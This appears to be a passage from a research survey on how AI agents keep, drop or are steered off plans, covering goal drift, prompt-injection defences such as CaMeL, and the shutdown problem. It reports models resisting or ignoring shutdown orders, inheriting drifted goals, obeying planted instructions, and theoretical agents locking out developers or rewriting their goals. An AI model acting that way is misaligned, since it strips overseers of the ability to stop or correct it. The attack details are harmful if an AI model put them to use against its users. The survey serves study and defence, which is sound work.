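| The backup is no longer available | Stop and report that it cannot finish |
| The backup contains another company's records | Stop and ask a person what to do |

Ordinary software can check the first three triggers without the model, but the model has to read some of the records to check the fourth. A designer can decide whether this last check is worth making the way Schut and Wooldridge's agent decides whether to deliberate. Suppose one backup in a hundred contains the wrong company's data, migrating such a backup would be worth −200, and reading a sample would reveal half of these mix-ups. The check then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1, so the agent should make it if doing so lowers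 the plan's value by less than that.

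## How language-model agents keep, drop and are steered off their plans

A record of intentions like the database agent's affects the agent's actions only if something makes the agent follow it. A language model produces each piece of text from its context, meaning the text it is currently given, and from what it learned in training. It carries nothing else from one step to the next. A lasting plan must therefore be kept in the context, in notes the agent can reread, or in the program that calls the model.

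### Where the plan is

*COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's context into a fixed part, which holds the request and tool descriptions, and a part that grows with every thought, tool call and result. The growing part can bury a plan written at the start, or push it out once the context is full. In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, agents that worked in a single context were good at continuing with sound plans but poor at recognizing that a plan had failed.

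In COMPASS, one model does the task, another watches it and decides when to revise the plan or stop, and a third condenses the history into a short brief. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.4 per cent with this setup, compared with 29.8 per cent as a single agent with tools for reviewing its own reasoning and managing its context.

A model may also hold a plan in its internal activity, but such plans seem to be short. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small, older models to write long lists of guesses at people's heights. A model's internal state predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones. Predictions a few numbers ahead became more accurate as the list grew. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that a model's plan shifts at first and settles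 as its own text accumulates. A simpler explanation is that the models, which always wrote their most likely next token, fell into predictable patterns.

The same model can be naive, resolute or sophisticated, depending on the program that runs it. If the program prompts the model for the next step after every result, the agent solves the problem afresh each time, as a naive agent does. If the program stores the first plan and carries it out, the agent is resolute. To make the agent sophisticated, the program would have to prompt the model to predict its own later choices, and the predictions would have to be right. Many agents fall somewhere in between, because the model's context contains both the old plan and the new results, and the model may follow either.

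### Removing the store of commitments

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested an agent that kept its plan in the program around the language model. The agent played puzzle games whose rules it had to discover. The model could only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. Ordinary code checked the hypotheses against what happened in the game and compiled a plan that the agent consulted when choosing its next move.

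With this store of commitments switched on, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan was 0.00. Switching off only the store raised the rate to 1.00, meaning the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step.

To measure this, the code still computed the plan that the full system would have adopted but hid it from the agent, so the agent "abandoned" a plan it had never seen. The result shows that the model did not arrive at the same plan by itself, which is less surprising than a model dropping a plan it had been following. The result also comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the rate could be calculated for only two of the three runs without the store. The agent did not complete a level in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs, so the experiment can't show whether keeping to the plan was useful.

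### Failing investments and half-full nets

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) looked for this in o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed o4-mini, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

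In the first of four designs, the model played a finance executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. It gave the original division an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first investment, the model gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. In the second design, the model advised another executive and endorsed none of 500 proposals to reinvest in a division that had done badly.

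The other two designs produced a lot of escalation. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one decided and the other only advised. In the last design, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it and feared for their job. It gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. This is weak evidence of escalation, because the stock options gave the character a present reason to support the division, and the model may have just been acting out the role.

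*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with people in a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. A full net earns a point, but a net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The offers change gradually but sometimes jump.

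Suppose a player has 20 crabs in a net that holds 33, and the offer of crabs then falls to 1 a round while the offer of octopuses rises to 6. If the offers stay there, filling the net with crabs takes 13 more rounds, while starting again with octopuses takes six. The player should switch, but people tend to carry on with their first choice for too long.

The table shows the results of 40 runs for each model. The indifference point is how much better switching has to be than staying before the player is equally likely to do either. It is zero for an ideal player and negative for one that switches too readily.

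| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Centaur's developers trained it on data from psychology experiments, yet it behaved least like the people in this one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. Gemini's similarity to people may mean little, since the human data were public and the model may have trained on them. Centaur dates from 2024 and the other four models from 2025.

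Claude behaved more like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, than like a resolute player. Claude was told that offers could jump, so a plan made at the outset should have included a rule for when to switch, and a resolute player would have followed that rule too.

### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its instructed goal during a long task. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues found it in several models that managed a simulated stock portfolio. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026).

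The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told each agent to maximize profit. Over 30 steps, the agent received stakeholder messages and news items pressing it to buy shares in low-emission companies instead. When all the money is invested, the drift score is the fraction held in the wrong stocks, so an agent with 30 per cent of its money in them scores 0.3. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, an older one, showed more than small fluctuations.

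The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Their context included the original instructions, but also 30 steps of another agent disregarding them. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning, usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

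In a harder version, the agent had to pursue low emissions for a time and then go back to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini played the first 42 steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected the portfolio within ten steps of taking over. Many of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares.

Part of this may have been a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini drifted after a handover, but not when the prompt said that the goal applied to shares the agent already held. The other models improved little or not at all with the clearer prompt. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where taking over from another agent had a quite different effect, so the portfolio results may not apply to other tasks.

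An agent can also pursue a goal for too long. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal. Without reasoning, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

These models sometimes treated the record of an agent's past actions as a guide to what it should do. More generally, agreeing to small requests can make a model more likely to comply with later ones. A resolute agent must be able to distinguish the plan it adopted from habits it has developed or inherited. The database agent's software could help by restating the goal at every handover and keeping the log of past actions separate from the instructions.

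### Whether beliefs move coherently

Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents make the same choices only if they update their beliefs correctly, among other conditions. Several recent papers propose tests of whether language models update correctly. The tests use the fact that an agent's present confidence should equal the average of its possible later confidences, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

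*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the property into a measurement. It fits a straight line to many changes of belief,

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief,

and checks the slope β₁, which should be zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to an agent that chooses a series of experiments. A positive slope means entrenchment, and a negative one means overreaction. For example, if β₀ is −0.05 and β₁ is 0.1, an agent that starts out 90 per cent confident will on average become 4 points more confident, and one that starts at 20 per cent will become 3 points less confident. Each tends to move further in the direction it already leaned.

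An agent can have a slope of zero and still update incorrectly. If its confidence rose by an average of 6 points from every starting level, the slope would be zero, but the rise would be predictable.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores a model by the correlation between its changes of belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. It measures beliefs as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. When the database agent's test fails, its probability that the backup is sound should fall from 0.9 to 0.36, which lowers the log-odds by 2.77. The faulty rule lowers the probability only to 0.85, and the log-odds by 0.46. The score can show that a model's beliefs move in the wrong direction or at the wrong times, but an agent whose log-odds always moved a sixth as far as they should would still get a perfect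 score.

A model's beliefs might also change when it has learned nothing new. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's repeated answers to the same question, with its earlier answers in the context. The earlier answers contain no outside evidence, so they should not shift later ones in a predictable direction. If they do, an agent that rereads its own notes could become more confident in a plan just because it has written the plan down several times.

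#### Acting against a belief

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not act on them. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the expected value an agent gives up by not taking the act that is best by its own beliefs. If the database agent is 36 per cent confident in the backup and migrates anyway, its gap is 22, because migrating is worth −22 and stopping is worth 0. The measure leaves out losses from not knowing enough. Knowing whether the backup was sound would add a further 3.6, but the agent can't be blamed for lacking that information.

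Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, in a maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions, estimating the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferring from its moves how much it valued each position.

The model's average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made it choose without reasoning first and 0.268 after reasoning, which means that reasoning brought its moves closer to its estimated beliefs. Reasoning did not seem to give the model a clearer idea of where it was, since its position became harder to read from its internal activity. In three failures that the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

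The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. On positions left out of the fitting, they predicted 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four possible moves.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier. Someone who checks the second half of the reasoning for signs that the agent is reconsidering may therefore be looking after it has already chosen.

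These findings are a problem for sophisticated choice, which requires an agent to predict its own later acts. Knowing what it will believe isn't enough for an agent like this, because its acts don't always follow from its beliefs.

### Instructions planted in the data

In most of these experiments, the agents received honest information. But agents also read web pages, emails and files that an attacker may have written. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in such material so that the model will follow them instead of its user's. An agent that replans after everything it reads is especially exposed, because it bases its new plans partly on the planted text.

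The danger is greater when the user leaves more open. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared requests that name an action with requests, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", that let the content the agent reads determine the action. A standard attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the content determined the action. Where the user had named the action, it succeeded in 43 to 64 per cent, depending on whether details such as a payment amount were left to the content.

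#### Fixing the plan first

One defence is to make the plan before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues call this plan-then-execute in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a fixed address. Text planted in the calendar can't add a third action or change the address, but it can still alter the email's contents. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the principle as planning in a trusted state and then treating the plan as immutable.

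CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further by using two models. The first receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes the plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but it has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. It could, for instance, block a tool call that would send a private record to a stranger. *CaMeLoT*, a successor to CaMeL, adds ways to verify a plan before it runs. *ACE*, a related design, first writes an abstract plan using only trusted information, then selects the apps to carry it out and checks the completed plan before running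 it.

All of these designs amount to resolute choice. The agent settles its plan before it sees the evidence, and carries it out even if a model that read the evidence would now prefer something else. The plan can still respond to what the agent finds, through branches such as "migrate if the test passes", but the agent can't add new branches along the way. The model that made the plan never sees the material that might lead it to revise the plan, so the agent has no temptation to resist and, like Holton's smoker, doesn't reconsider.

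#### Measured security and lost usefulness

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent delegates parts of a task to others. They ran five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on 949 tasks each, all with planted instructions. They turned off CaMeL's policies, so the experiment tested only the fixed plan.

Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older model, but 1.5 per cent for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. When every agent used CaMeL, the average fell to 0.2 per cent. All the remaining successes occurred when one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction. Both agents kept to their plans, but the second had based its plan on the untrusted text. The researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and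 data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

Fixing the plan in advance also made the agents less useful. On a set of industrial tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. One reason is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers had to add full descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

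Whether multi-CaMeL is worth using depends on how often the agent meets planted instructions and how much damage they can do. If a completed task is worth 1 and one task in a hundred contains an attack, then multi-CaMeL, averaged over the five models, gives up 0.248 per task to prevent a successful attack with probability 0.01 × 0.129. That is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 192 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Leaking a customer database may well be that harmful, but sending a garbled meeting invitation is not. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the threshold is about 1,900, because attacks rarely succeeded against them even without multi-CaMeL.

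These thresholds are rough, since the attack rates and the lost usefulness come from different sets of tasks. They are also probably too high, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker can adapt. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against attacks that improve with feedback. One filter that had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let 28 per cent of the adapted ones through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

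### What a fixed plan lets through

A fixed plan protects an agent against planted instructions much better than against false facts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested defences against planted data that misleads the agent without giving it instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| CaMeL with no tracking of data | 25.0% |
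| CaMeL with ordinary tracking | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Plan-then-execute helped little because these attacks didn't need to change the plan. Ordinary tracking did hardly better than no tracking, because the software dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value from a document. Strict tracking kept the labels and also followed how one value can indirectly influence another. It stopped every attack in the test, but someone has to write policies that cover everything the agent might do, which is much harder outside a test.

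The attacker who tampers with unsound backups so that they pass the test exploits the same weakness. CaMeL would run the database agent's program as written, which migrates after a pass. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. False data can also decide which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. If the branch depends on private information, an outsider who sees which one the agent took may learn something about that information. Strict policies could prevent the migration by treating the test result as untrusted, but the agent would then need other evidence that the backup was sound.

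A fixed plan also prevents the agent from responding to legitimate information that the plan didn't anticipate. If the second model finds another company's records in the backup, it can report this only if the program prompts it to, and the program will stop only if it has a branch for stopping. Some requests can't be planned in advance. The steps for "do all the tasks on my to-do list", for example, depend on what is on the list. Ma and colleagues found that on many requests like this, two defences that restrict the agent to actions derived from the user's request allowed it only to read. This kept the attack rate low but also prevented the agent from paying bills or sending messages.

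One of those two, Progent, can update its list of permitted actions during the task, which makes it a compromise between fixing the plan and replanning freely. It lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Against GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time with Progent and 52.4 per cent with no defence.

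## Which approach leaves an agent open to correction and shutdown

A fixed plan protects an agent from an attacker's text, but it can also make the agent ignore the people in charge of it. The database agent's operator might tell it to stop halfway through a migration, or its developer might give it a different goal. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop it or change its goal, and does not deceive them or disable their means of doing so.

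### Foreseeing a change of goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares what three kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite their own goals.

| Agent | Judges its future by | Expects its later acts to follow | Attitude to a change of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present or its later policy | Wants goals that are easier to satisfy |
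| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its later policy | Resists |

Suppose the database agent plans to test the backup and migrate tomorrow, which it values at 7.75, but its developer will change its goal tonight to writing reports. An ignorant agent assumes that it will still migrate tomorrow. It values the future at 7.75 whether or not the developer changes its goal, so it would give up nothing to prevent the change. A realistic agent foresees that it will write reports instead, which are worth 0 by its present goals, so it would give up as much as 7.75 to prevent the change.

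The ignorant agent is naive because it wrongly expects to follow its present plan, like Alice on her way past the doughnut shop. The realistic agent is sophisticated because it foresees that a new goal would change its behavior. It locks out the developer to prevent this, just as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song.

Ignorant agents can also be dangerous. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug. If it weights each step at 0.9 times the one before, its future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible value. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting that score, and is hard to stop. An ignorant agent may also use the bug, because it calculates the same value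 whether or not it does. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its later self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents make only harmless changes to themselves. But they point out that such an agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a badly chosen goal, and that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually might rewrite itself to stop learning.

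The theorems cover only changes that an agent makes to itself, and they don't show that a naive agent will let people switch it off. If the operator is going to cut the power tonight, even a naive agent can see that no migration will happen tomorrow. It has as much reason to prevent the shutdown as a sophisticated agent does, because the threat comes from outside and the agent can see it without predicting its own later goals.

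### When a resolute agent stops

A resolute agent stops if its plan includes a branch for stopping. With the plan "migrate if the test passes, but stop whenever the operator says so", it will stop even if by then it would rather finish. Without the stop clause, it will carry on when told to stop. A trigger for reconsidering the plan may not help, because an agent that deliberates again might decide to finish the job. The plan must also cover what the agent does before anyone tells it to stop. Otherwise, the agent could follow the plan and still avoid being stopped, for instance by migrating while the operator is asleep.

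An agent might itself add a branch for stopping if it thought the operator knew something it didn't. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss a model of this by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a human who will either let it act or switch it off. How much the robot gains by deferring depends on how unsure it is of what the human wants and how rational it thinks the human is.

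The database agent faces a similar choice if its operator can inspect the backup but makes the wrong decision with probability e. Before the test, the agent gives the backup a 0.9 chance of being sound. Migrating without asking is worth 5, and deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e = 9 − 13e,

so the agent should defer if e is below about 0.31. After a pass, it is 97.7 per cent sure of the backup, migrating is worth 8.86, and it should defer only if e is below about 0.09. If the operator is wrong one time in five, the agent will therefore defer before the test but not after a pass.

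Resoluteness makes no difference here if the agent chooses its own plan. The agent can predict that it will have no use for the operator's opinion after a pass, so the plan it calculates to be best ignores the operator in that case. If people want the agent to obey even when it is confident that they are wrong, they have to write that requirement into the plan themselves.

### Thornley's theorem about a shutdown button

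In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) tries to explain exactly why it is hard to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the basic case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These options affect only the probability that someone presses the button. Thornley assumes six conditions.

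1. Option set independence: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose.
2. Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each act, and uses these predictions to value its present acts.
3. Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
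4. Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
5. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. Better chances: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

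Thornley proves that an agent that meets all six conditions will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and will try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers to shut down. Backward induction turns each act into a gamble between staying on and shutting down. The third condition means that the attempt itself doesn't count for or against an act, and the sixth means that the agent picks whichever act gives the best chance of the result it prefers.

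For example, suppose the probability that someone presses the button is 0.5 if the database agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the press and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If staying on is worth 7.75 and shutting down is worth 0, the expected value is 3.88 for leaving the button alone, 6.98 for trying to prevent the press and 0.78 for trying to cause it, so the agent tries to prevent it.

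The theorem's condition about dynamic choice, backward induction, is weaker than sophisticated choice. The agent must look one step ahead and use its predictions, but they don't have to be right. The theorem therefore also covers a naive agent that looks ahead and wrongly expects to keep to its plan. The condition doesn't require separability either, because the prospects can include everything that has already happened. The theorem wouldn't cover an agent that never looked ahead, but Thornley doubts that such an agent could be useful.

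A resolute agent can also escape by breaking an assumption in Thornley's framework, that an agent never takes an act if it prefers another one available at the time. A resolute agent might leave the button alone because its plan requires it, even if it would now prefer to interfere. But an agent that already preferred to stay on when it was planning would not have chosen that plan, so a designer would again have to write it.

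Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent will usually care about the shutdown button. Suppose an agent looks for facts and may run for a short or a long time, finding between 0 and 5 facts in either case. It prefers more facts to fewer when the running times are equal. If its preferences are also transitive, complete and independent of the option set, it must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. By a third theorem, patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

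### Preferences with deliberate gaps

Thornley would avoid the theorems' conclusions by making the agent's preferences incomplete, like Abraham's. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. If two runs both ended at noon, it would prefer one that produced five facts to one that produced four. But it would have no preference between a run that ended at noon and one that ended in the evening, however many facts each produced. Thornley (2025) describes the wider project as borrowing from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering.

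Suppose such an agent can spend an hour blocking its shutdown button.

| | Facts if it shuts down at noon | Facts if it shuts down in the evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Block the button | 3 | 7 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts blocks the button, because it expects 6.6 facts if it does and 6 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Blocking gives it three facts instead of four if it is shut down at noon, and seven instead of eight if it is shut down in the evening, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley named the principle behind this choice timestep dominance in an online essay also called *The Shutdown Problem*.

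The usual objection is that these gaps expose the agent to a money pump like Gustafsson's with the apple and the orange. Suppose the agent is due to find five facts and shut down in the evening. A trader offers to swap this for five facts and a shutdown at noon, and then to swap that for four facts and a shutdown in the evening. The agent may accept both offers and end up with one fewer fact and the same shutdown time it started with.

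Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies with a rule for comparing whole plans. Under the rule, an agent does not complete a plan if it prefers another plan that was open to it at the start. When the second offer comes, accepting would complete the plan "accept both", which the agent ranks below "refuse both", so it refuses. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes Petersen's work as a complement to Thornley's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Thornley and Petersen among recent critics of the view that advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility.

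Petersen's rule makes the agent partly resolute. The agent has to remember what it gave up and let that limit its later choices, which violates separability, though it doesn't have to settle on a plan in advance. This memory could weaken the protection that Thornley wants. After the trader's first offer, the agent insists on five facts and a noon shutdown over four facts and an evening shutdown, although it is supposed to have no preference between runs of different lengths. If it could get the noon shutdown option only by having someone press the button, it might have a reason to care whether the button is pressed.

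Benavoli and colleagues propose a different repair, giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. A large but finite reward for obeying would be less safe, because if obeying is worth 50 and the rest of a job is worth 60, the agent finishes the job. With lexical priority, no job is valuable enough to justify disobeying. But the designer has to limit what counts as obeying, or the agent might neglect its work to make ever more certain that it hasn't missed an order.

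### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's theorem describes the wrong situation, because nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can change an AI agent's choice too, because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that respects people's wishes will also see a difference between influencing a shutdown button unprompted and doing so after being told to shut down, so it will not meet Thornley's third condition.

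The point about evidence is sound, but it helps only while the agent trusts the operator's judgement more than its own. As the database example shows, a confident agent may see little reason to defer to an operator who is wrong one time in five. Thornley doubts that developers could train an agent to have an aversion to interfering with the button that is strong and general enough to rely on. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning that it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. That may be true, but Thorstad is asking only about such catastrophes, and an agent that heeds those warnings could still finish a migration that its operator had told it to stop.

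Thorstad also objects that Thornley's proposal would reduce performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in simple grid games to collect as many coins as possible for each length of game, while choosing evenly between the lengths available. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that makes the game longer and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100, while an agent trained to be neutral about length presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer game could hold any number of coins. Similarly, a database agent that treated the end of its session as a shutdown might let half its sessions expire when it only needed to renew them.

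Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness is unusual because it compares an agent only with others whose games last equally long. Whether the loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and the experiments so far only partly settle the question.

### Experiments on orders to stop

Thorstad looks most closely at a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers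 at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by making the instructions clearer. Thorstad notes that this was one task, that carrying on did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from a single model.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted orders to stop into recorded tasks and let the agent check whether each order came from its trusted operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, both sets of software tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

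The researchers also ran trials in which the agent could not check the source of an order, and others in which they planted a false order in data the agent read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, source checkable | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
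| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on orders, most models either stopped for many false ones or ignored many genuine ones. A plan's branch for stopping should therefore specify whose orders count and how the agent can verify them. Even so, in the sessions with developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, but Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reveal the real cause.

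These orders arrived without warning, so the agents had no chance to prevent them. The trials measured whether an agent stops when told to, which is only part of what Thornley asks for. They did not test whether an agent that expected an order would act beforehand to avoid receiving it, the situation in which sophisticated choice is most dangerous.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

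Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version keeps the old red lines and adds a section requiring models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models should also report signs that they or their oversight have gone wrong, and say so when they disagree with a decision. In the terms used here, OpenAI wants models to be resolute about accepting correction while continuing to form and voice judgements. Other rules are less firm. Users can explicitly override some of them, and context alone can override the weakest, which OpenAI calls guidelines.

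OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on what somebody would have wanted. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. This rules out ignoring an order to stop on the grounds that the operator would have wanted the agent to finish if they had known what it knows. OpenAI says its current models fall short of the new text of its Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

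Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. But the constitution also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument it came up with itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. This is closer to McClennen's resolute agent than to Holton's smoker, who never reopens the question.

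One can defend such firmness even if some arguments for crossing a limit are good. Suppose crossing it would be worth 100 if the argument were right and −1,000 if it were wrong. The agent should then cross only if the argument is at least 91 per cent likely to be right. A skilful manipulator will try to make the agent surer than that, so the agent's confidence after hearing the argument is a poor guide. If only one in ten of the arguments that convince the agent is right, crossing whenever it is convinced is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −890 on average. The agent does better to decide beforehand not to cross, like van Fraassen's diner, who arranges a taxi before the first drink.

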